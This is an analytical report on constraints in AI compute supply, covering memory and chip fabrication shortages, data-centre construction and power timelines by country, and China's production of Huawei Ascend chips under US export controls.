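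AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they already bought such a high share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that getting more required more production. That high share does not prove a shortage by itself, because hardly anyone else buys HBM.

**Memory.** Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities, and all three had sold their 2026 output in advance. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so every expansion leaves much less memory for phones and computers. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50 percent by the end of 2026. Because it has only about a fifth of the market, this would raise world capacity by about 10 percent, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP does not expect new fabs from SK Hynix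 and Micron to reach mass production before 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

**Processors.** TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100 percent since late that year, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Customers have booked its newer 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as all the capacity of a fourth Arizona fab that TSMC has not started building. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity and did not get it.

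In May, CNAS cited an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TSMC's CoWoS packaging was "tight but easing". In July, Wei still called it "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was still in short supply in September, along with 3- and 2-nanometre processors. Packaging has probably eased only relative to processors and memory. It also has more alternatives, since Intel offers a competing method and outside packaging companies are expanding.

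**Lithography machines** print the circuit patterns on wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) type that the most advanced chips require. Customers want memory so badly that they have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines, but their money does not help ASML build the machines sooner. CNAS identifies clean rooms as a main reason why chip production responds slowly, so lithography was probably not the tightest limit in 2026, but it could become so when the many fabs now under construction all need machines.

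Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate shortages, because worried customers sign longer contracts, so rental prices are more convincing evidence. The cost of renting a chip normally falls as better ones appear, but by IFP's figures the hourly price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the shortage had spread to manufacturers of older kinds of chips, who were raising prices.

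It is less clear when supply will catch up. In April, Wei expected it to do so in 2027. In June, he said TSMC was speeding up its expansion and "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The bookings through 2028 suggest customers expect a longer wait.

### What could a government speed up?

**Priority orders** could help within months, but only by moving one customer ahead of another. The American priority ratings of 1942 had the same limitation. The United States can give orders to Nvidia and Micron, but it lacks jurisdiction over most of the important fabs, which are in Taiwan and South Korea.

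The United States already gives its own customers a weak form of priority. Since January 2026, companies that want to export chips such as the H200 to China have had to certify that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s, which use the same type of memory. The United States would lose about 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. This assumes memory makers cannot produce more of that memory and Nvidia would otherwise have used all of it for American orders. The second assumption is plausible, because in March Nvidia moved production capacity from H200s to Rubin chips for customers such as OpenAI and Google.

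Diverting production from phone chips would increase the supply of AI chips, but much of that shift has already happened. SemiAnalysis expected AI to take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. If a government had reserved all of that output for AI in 2026, the supply of 3-nanometre AI chips would have risen by two thirds, or less than seven months of growth at the current pace. In 2027 the gain would be 16 percent, or about two months of growth.

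The potential gain is larger if the government also takes over slightly older production lines. TSMC says its 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and it is already converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Only 12 percent of advanced output went to the big AI designers in 2025, so diverting all of it to them could in principle have produced eight times as many AI processors. But there would not have been nearly enough memory or packaging for them. Data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips from the same fabs.

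AI already accounts for most of the demand for working memory, so diverting the rest to AI would less than double AI's supply. High prices are already diverting some of it without any government order. Analysts expected the memory shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 percent. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some gaming chips by 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI.

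**Subsidies** work more slowly. Chipmakers already have money to build new plants, but like the munitions companies of 1940, they fear that demand will collapse once the plants are finished. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, up from about $40 billion in 2025, and some customers have offered to pay double the normal price for its processors. A government could probably achieve more by promising to buy unsold output or cover part of the loss on an empty fab than by adding to construction budgets. A fab started in early 2027 because of such a promise would reach full output between 2030 and 2032.

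No government has shown that it can much shorten the time it takes to build an advanced fab and ramp up its production. Existing fabs can produce a little more for a time by postponing maintenance, but TSMC has already done this.

### What does faster growth cost?

Economists call the extra expense of expanding quickly an *adjustment cost*. It covers the premium that buyers pay when suppliers, builders and toolmakers are all busy. GATE includes an equation for the cost of new compute, which one can rearrange to show how many times the normal price a buyer pays on average:

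*cost multiplier = ((1 + a·g)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·g)*

Here *g* is the compute added in a year divided by the existing stock, *a* is the number of years the industry needs to adjust, and *χ* determines how steeply costs rise. GATE sets *a* at 2 and *χ* at 4. Adding as much compute in a year as already exists (*g* = 1) then costs (3⁴ − 1)/8 = 10 times the normal price. The table also shows the results at both ends of GATE's parameter ranges.

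| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Gentle (*a* = 1, *χ* = 3) | Default (*a* = 2, *χ* = 4) | Steep (*a* = 4, *χ* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |

In every column, adding the same compute over a longer period is cheaper. The extra cost of building faster depends almost entirely on two assumptions, the exponent and the adjustment time, *a*. GATE uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and simply assumes a higher one for compute because the chip supply chain is complicated. The two-year adjustment time comes from VerWey's data on the start of production. If Wei's three to five years to full output is a better guide, *a* should be closer to 4, and doubling the stock within a year would cost 39 times the normal price. The paper's illustration of the adjustment time is also misleading, because it puts the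 wasted share of investment at about 70 percent in a simpler example, while the equation gives about 27 percent.

GATE's default values do not match recent experience very well. The world's stock of AI compute has been more than doubling each year, so under those values buyers should have been paying around ten times the normal price. Instead they paid roughly the prices used to set GATE's normal cost, and performance per dollar kept improving. One reason is that AI companies could take capacity from other industries, which will become harder as their share grows. TSMC also rations its output instead of selling it to the highest bidder, so prices understate the shortage.

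The equation leaves out how much warning manufacturers receive. If the stock grows equally fast, an expansion planned for years costs the same as one that a government demands overnight. The equation therefore probably overstates the cost of planned growth and understates the cost of an emergency expansion. In the equation, more money always buys more compute, but CNAS notes that long-term contracts have made some additional chip capacity unavailable at any price.

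## How long does it take to turn new chips into working data centres?

A large American data centre takes about two years to go from approval to running its first chips. That is shorter than the three to five years a fab needs to reach full output, but much longer than the four months between making a processor and shipping the finished chip. Developers therefore have to start building more than a year before the chips for the site exist.

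### From approval to first operation

A developer needs land, permission to build and, if the site will burn gas for its own electricity, an air quality permit. Builders then clear the land and put up the shell, and other crews install the electrical equipment and cooling system. A site that draws on the grid also needs an agreement with the local utility, which may have to build a new line or substation, and *transformers*, which lower the voltage from long-distance lines to a level the site can use. The servers come last. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for interior work, racks and networking, or longer if the power or cooling equipment is late.

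Many of these steps can run in parallel. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment, describe how Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana went through construction and air permitting at the same time. Almost 500 megawatts (MW) were online within 18 months. But nobody can install servers before the building is ready or run them without power and cooling. Roughly, then:

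*time to power = longest of (building, cooling, electricity supply) + installation*

Suppose the building takes 12 months, the cooling 13 and a grid connection 25, all starting at the same time, and installation then takes another 5. The first chips run after 30 months, and finishing the building half a year early would not change that. If on-site gas turbines can supply electricity after 13 months, the total falls to 18. Getting the turbines sooner would not help, because the cooling would still take 13 months.

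Developers can also order electrical equipment before they have a project. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Ordering early shortens the wait after approval, but it may leave the buyer with turbines and no customer.

### Ten countries compared

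Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the time to power of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries:

| Country | Months to first running chips |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Most of the others (Australia, Canada, Finland, France and India) fall between two and three years.

The American estimate of 24 months has the most data behind it. In 20 large projects from Epoch AI's database, sites with their own power started operating after an average of 13 months, and sites on the grid after 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, because queues are getting longer and the database may over-represent fast projects, and then averaged the two. Few sites will take 24 months, because the two routes differ by a year.

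The other estimates are rougher because they are approximate medians that the researchers judged rather than calculated. Their figure of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India rests mainly on two projects by one company. The researchers usually count from when a developer announces a project, often with a permit already in hand, so a country where buying land and early planning take years will look faster than it is. They stop counting when the first chips run, and assume the site takes another 12 months to reach 100 MW.

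The Emirati estimate also predates the war with Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres in the country in March 2026. The UAE ranks first for both speed and the value of a data centre, but it drops to sixth in the researchers' long-war scenario, which adds a year's delay and higher building and insurance costs.

### What does a year's delay cost?

The same study puts the value of the American site at roughly $10 billion over its life and calculates how much various setbacks would take away:

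| Change | Loss, $ million |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about 550 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | 172 |

The estimated cost of a year's delay is only $550 million, even though the site would earn almost $200 million a month at full capacity, because the site still earns the revenue later and the chips are bought later too. The researchers discount future money at about 6 percent a year, so moving a $10 billion project back by a year costs 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 percent of its value, which is $570 million. Discounting therefore accounts for almost the whole estimate.

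The loss would be larger if the chips had already arrived. The researchers assume that owners replace chips every four years and that rental prices fall as newer models appear, so a chip that spent its first year in a warehouse would miss its most profitable year. They also leave out what an AI company loses when a competitor trains a better model first.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions that Nvidia's GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour, that customers use 70 percent of the capacity, and that revenue is equal in all ten countries. The researchers warn that the results change considerably if later generations of chips are more or less profitable than this one. The calculation is also uneven over short periods because it discounts by whole years. Four times the three-month loss would be $712 million, more than the loss from a full year.

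Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that time to power matters more than any other supply-side factor. This ranking depends partly on which changes one compares, since there is no natural way to equate a year's delay with a doubling of electricity prices. Demand matters more than either delay or electricity prices. A 5 percent rise in revenue would add about 8.5 percent to the site's value, while a year's delay would reduce it by 5.5 percent.

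For a government in a technological rivalry, the delay may matter more than its financial cost suggests. Germany is 18 months slower than the United States. If the computing power of chips sold worldwide keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will roughly quadruple in that time. Relative to the market, a German site would then be about a quarter as large when it opened as a US site of the same size started at the same time.

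### Abilene and Colossus

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The Carnegie study says in one place that the first phase took 13 months, and in another cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 16 months from the start of construction. It gives the size of this phase as 147 MW, which equals Epoch AI's figure of 105 MW for the computing hardware plus its usual 40 percent for cooling and other overheads.

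By November 2026 the hardware at Abilene could draw about 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The first phase was an eighth of that, and the rest took over a year longer.

xAI's Colossus sites in Tennessee grew even faster. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 went from 35 MW to 139 MW in three weeks in the summer of 2024. Colossus 2 had no chips running at the end of February 2025 and 239 MW of them by mid-October.

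At Colossus 1, xAI brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits, so the site is a poor guide to what other developers can do legally. In an emergency, a government could waive the permits for everyone, though this would do some harm to the health of people nearby. Developers would still have to wait for turbines.

### Queues for turbines and transformers

| Equipment | Waiting time | Date of figure |
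|---|---|---|
| On-site power for a US data centre | 1–2 years | June 2026 |
| Large gas turbines, Siemens Energy | 3 years or more | August 2026 |
| Large gas turbines, GE Vernova | about 5 years for a new reservation | July 2026 |
| Large transformers, North America | over 2 years on average, up to 5 | June 2026 |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks on average | mid-2025 |

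GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had almost 70 GW on order (Penrod (2026), *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts global manufacturing capacity at 60–70 GW a year, so these two companies' orders alone equal almost three years of world production at full capacity. Wood Mackenzie also described lead times of six years, and some data centre developers are now looking for used turbines (EconoTimes (2026), *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*).

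Smaller turbines and gas engines arrive sooner, so on-site power can still save a year or more. But on-site power costs more than grid electricity in most places, and it becomes difficult at sites that need gigawatts. Most operators treat it as a temporary source until they get a grid connection. Manufacturers are expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

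Transformers may be harder to speed up. People were still citing an average wait of 128 weeks for large ones in August 2026, but that figure comes from a survey in the second quarter of 2025, according to CFi.CN's Chinese news report *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026). With that wait, a transformer ordered on the day of approval would arrive after 29 months, five months after the typical American site is supposed to be running. Developers who meet the 24-month estimate must have ordered earlier, found a site with spare equipment or generated their own power.

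In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, Gordon (2026) expects the American transformer shortage to last through 2030. Making transformers takes skilled manual labour and a special magnetic steel that only one American company produces. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030. If that takes four years, capacity will grow by 11 percent a year, a rate that would double it in almost seven years.

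Each utility orders transformers to its own specifications, so a spare that fits one substation may be useless at another. Gordon therefore doubts that the government could build a useful stockpile to cover such a long wait, and recommends simpler common designs, along with schemes that let utilities share spares. Common designs would also help production.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect transformer supply to fall well behind American demand as early as 2027 (Trapnell 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centres could account for up to two thirds of the gap in grid equipment, and a trade disruption would raise the transformer shortfall to 25 percent (Tuddenham 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Some companies, however, told POWER Magazine that there is no real shortage.

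The queues probably contain some projects that nobody will build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that, according to industry insiders, two thirds of data centre requests for grid power disappear when developers have to pay to keep their place in the queue. Charging for a place could therefore move real projects forward without any new transformers. Flexible use of the grid could do the same, because the grid has to meet a few hours of peak demand but has spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate 110 GW of new data centres if these cut their demand 1 percent of the time.

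### Electricity in the United States and China

China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16.1 percent more than a year earlier (Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026)). That implies an increase of about 540 GW in one year, more than 40 percent of total US capacity of roughly 1,250 GW. The United States planned to add 86 GW in 2026, mostly solar, wind and batteries, according to official data cited in Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer*.

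China's installed power generation capacity had reached 4,010 GW by the end of May 2026 (Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026)). Chinese developers finish many projects at the end of the year, so the increase of only 120 GW in five months doesn't necessarily mean that growth is slowing. CEEP-BIT, a research centre in Beijing, reported that they had added 398 GW in 2025 by October, which leaves about 140 GW for the last two months of that year.

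These figures exaggerate China's advantage because solar and wind, which make up almost half of Chinese capacity, produce much less than their maximum over a year. Electricity use is a better measure. China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to S&P Global, and the industry expected use to grow 5–6 percent in 2026 (Zhitong Finance's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026)), which would add at least 500 terawatt-hours. The United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023, and Gordon cites a forecast that demand will grow nearly 3 percent in 2027, which would add around 130 terawatt-hours.

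By this measure, China is expanding about four times as fast, rather than six. Its extra 500 terawatt-hours could run 57 GW of equipment around the clock, more than half of what Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use worldwide by 2030. But most of it will go to factories, homes and other users.

China also builds power lines quickly. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), compares a 1,287-mile Chinese line built in under three years with a 732-mile American line that spent more than 15 years in planning before construction began in 2023. This compares Chinese building time with American planning time, so it is not like for like. Still, a line that needs 15 years of permits and reviews could not be built in response to a crisis.

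### Power without chips

Spare electricity helps only a country that has chips to plug in:

*working chips = smaller of (chips on hand, available power ÷ power per chip)*

At Abilene, about 100,000 GB200 chips needed a little over 200 MW. At that rate, a country with 100,000 such chips and 1,000 MW ready could run all of them, but about 800 MW would go unused, and another power station would add no compute. A second country with 500,000 chips and only 200 MW could also run about 100,000, but each extra megawatt would let it switch on about 500 more.

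Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Yet in 2025 it hosted 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, compared with about three quarters in the United States. Huawei's Horinger site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Plentiful power still has some value to such a country because it makes less efficient chips practical to run. It would also let China put a large shipment of chips to work quickly if export controls loosened or its own fabs improved. Cheap electricity matters less, since an American AI data centre spends under 5 percent of its revenue on power in the Carnegie study's main scenario.

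Parts of the American industry resemble the second country. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has named power, rather than a surplus of compute, as the company's biggest problem. *Short circuit* (Bazilian and Baker, 2026) reports that two finished data centres in Silicon Valley stood idle because the equipment to supply them with electricity was unavailable. Yet chipmakers had sold out too. Both shortages can exist at once, because one company may have chips but no site while another has a site but no chips. Rising rental prices for chips don't show whether chips or powered sites are scarcer overall, because the rent also covers the building and the electricity.

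### How large can one site get?

The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI estimates.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
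| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (forecast in June) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

The trend rests on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. That range includes the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales, so it is unclear whether the biggest sites are growing faster than the industry as a whole.

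The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt. That is also why Colossus 2 could lead in computing capacity while New Carlisle drew more electricity, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026.

In June, Epoch AI expected no site to surpass Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027, when several very large projects would bring the capacity of the largest site back to its trend. By September, it expected Colossus 2 to grow from 946 MW to 1,531 MW in February 2027. These forecasts assume developers keep to their schedules, and Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings.

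### Public opposition

American developers have been fast partly because they could avoid states where building is difficult, but that is becoming harder. Polls show that data centres are unpopular, and legislators have proposed bills to block new ones in Virginia, the traditional centre of the industry, and in lightly regulated Georgia and Oklahoma. Many cities and counties have considered similar measures. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium.

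Opponents worry about electricity bills, pollution and jobs, and the concern about bills has some basis. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Newsweek that utilities have to outbid wealthy data centre developers for scarce transformers and pass the extra cost on to customers. Gordon recommends charging data centres higher rates and taxing their electricity to pay for the grid. By the Carnegie figures, even a 50 percent rise in electricity prices would reduce the value of a 100 MW site by $221 million, less than half the cost of a year's delay. Developers could therefore afford to pay a lot for local consent if it saved them a year.

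Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest bans are unlikely to pass, but they do not estimate how many months opposition adds to a typical project. Siemens Energy's executives did not expect the November 2026 midterm elections to slow turbine orders from data centres (Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). However, the company has years of orders to fill, so it would be among the last to notice a slowdown. If opposition added a year to the typical American project, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

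## How fast can China expand its own supply of AI chips?

China has enough electricity to run many more AI chips than it can make. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to a study that Epoch AI updated in September. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no foreign memory. Stockpiled parts explain some of this apparent fall, because in 2026 Huawei is using up the last of the processors and memory it acquired in bulk before American export controls cut off the supply.

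### What the controls block

The controls affect several stages of production. Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell chips in China, although exporters can apply to sell the older H200. TSMC isn't allowed to make AI processors for Huawei. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China also can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

Chinese chipmakers can still use older deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, uses them to print fine patterns in several passes, which takes more machine time and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, because it doubts China will have its own advanced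 lithography machines before 2030.

A less mature process also leaves more defects on each wafer, and large chips suffer most. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that work is

*yield = e^(−D × A)*

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the chip. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 18 percent of 665 mm² dies would work. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two of that size.) At 400 mm² the yield would be 35 percent.

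This is probably why Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each. On these assumptions, each wafer gives more than three times as many working dies and twice as much working silicon. But the 950 has only about half the computing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei's Ascend chips also take longer to make. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished processor, compared with three months on similar TSMC lines, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Even with spare capacity, a Chinese order for more chips would take about five months longer to produce finished processors.

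### More wafers and larger clusters

SMIC has very little spare capacity. It ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026). It could make 1.117 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, 2 percent more than in the previous quarter. Domestic demand is strong, and China accounted for 90.8 percent of revenue, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

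Most of those wafers carry ordinary chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These are twelve-inch wafers, with 2.25 times the area of eight-inch wafers, so the 2026 figure equals about 12 percent of SMIC's total. If capacity kept growing by a third a year, it would double in 29 months, while the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles in about nine months.

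Even so, Patel and colleagues expected memory, not processors, to be the bottleneck. They calculated that China could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese memory alone.

Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a newer design connects 8,192. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems and that its largest clusters can support a million processors (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026).

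Larger clusters let a customer use more chips for one job, but they don't add computing power, and some of the chips have to wait for data from distant parts of the network. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much time they lose. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. It now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, but only to run its models, and TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

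### Chinese memory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has 10 percent of the world market for ordinary working memory by revenue, but it has found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) much harder to make. In October 2026, only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E, an advanced version, was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. These figures come from Reuters sources cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

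CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of December, because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory that they will pay a high price for it. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 percent, the same wafers would give 2.8 times as much usable memory. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

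No Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). But Huawei was shipping chips with HBM that it calls its own, without naming the manufacturer.

### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Because memory is the scarcest input, Epoch AI works out Huawei's future output from the supply of HBM:

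*chips = (wafers × memory per wafer × yield × Huawei's share) ÷ memory per chip*

It multiplies the result by each chip's computing speed in H100-equivalents. The wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese designers take more.

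Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches these wafer production rates only in December, and allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

For 2026, the study also counts chips with other kinds of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
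|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.6% |
| Ascend 910C | Stored foreign HBM, or HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |

The chip counts and the total of 880,000 are Epoch AI's estimates. The split of computing power assumes that each 950 equals half an H100, which leaves about 0.8 of an H100 for each 910C. The 910C is older but faster by this measure, so the chips that use foreign memory provide 39 percent of the computing power even though they are only 29 percent of the chips.

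The 1 percent forecast for 2028 covers only chips with Chinese HBM, so it should be compared with the 0.5 percent figure, not the 4 percent one. Huawei's output of these chips rises about eightfold in two years, to just under a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's output rises about fourfold, to nearly 100 million. Huawei's share therefore doubles, but from a very small base, and the gap in yearly output widens by more than 70 million H100-equivalents.

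Epoch AI also separates the gap into a part due to the quantity of memory and a part due to the chips:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating text. By that measure, Huawei's Chinese-HBM output is 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably use less of each chip's rated speed, which would lower its effective share. The study compares two companies rather than two countries, so it leaves out chips from Cambricon and Google.

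The news from CXMT suggests that the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026. CXMT had not begun even limited production of HBM3E by late October, so it can't have supplied much HBM by December unless it was making more of an older type. Huawei could also have another supplier.

Still, another estimate supports the same broad picture. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even though the estimate assumes that Huawei doubles its production from two million chips in 2026 to four million in 2027, numbers that TrendForce describes as highly optimistic.

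### Living off stored parts

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and about 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain about two million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million to make them if a fifth of chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. The TSMC dies alone would therefore have been enough for both years of production while SMIC expanded.

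China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mattered even more. China bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement on 2 December 2024 and the deadline on 31 December. A 910C needs eight stacks, so that month's shipments could equip about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei sold in all of 2025. The delay between announcing the rule and enforcing it gave China time to soften its effect for a year or more.

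Starting stock minus use shows how long the memory lasted:

| Foreign HBM | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| China's purchases before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's assumed share (80 percent) | 10.4 |
| Huawei's use in late 2024 and 2025, including packaging losses | 7.6 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

After packaging losses, 2.8 million memory stacks are enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because smuggled memory replaced some of the stored memory in 2025. The total of 430,000 chips equals about eight months of production at the previous year's rate.

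In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China's stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and chip output to collapse in 2026. Their forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to the later estimate of 240,000. But total output will be about five times as high, because the stockpile lasted longer than they expected and Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM.

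That chip, the 950PR, went into mass production in early 2026, a little over a year after the memory controls took effect. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which is tolerable when a model processes a user's prompt but slows it down when it generates the answer. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, so Huawei's decision to use it for half its chips shows the extent of the shortage.

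In Scott's terms, the reserve of 13 million stacks lasted until P-day for an inferior substitute but not for HBM, which CXMT still couldn't make well almost two years after the controls. The reserve lasted long enough to redesign a product, but not long enough to build a new branch of the memory industry.

Chip prices are rising as the stockpile runs down. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Popa cites smaller increases of 20 to 50 percent in September at Huawei and three other Chinese designers.

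A stockpiled memory stack can go into only one chip, but a stockpiled chipmaking tool can raise the production rate for years, as long as its owner can maintain it. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to lose access to them. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American export rules about six months late, or never, and SMIC and other Chinese companies placed rush orders in the meantime.

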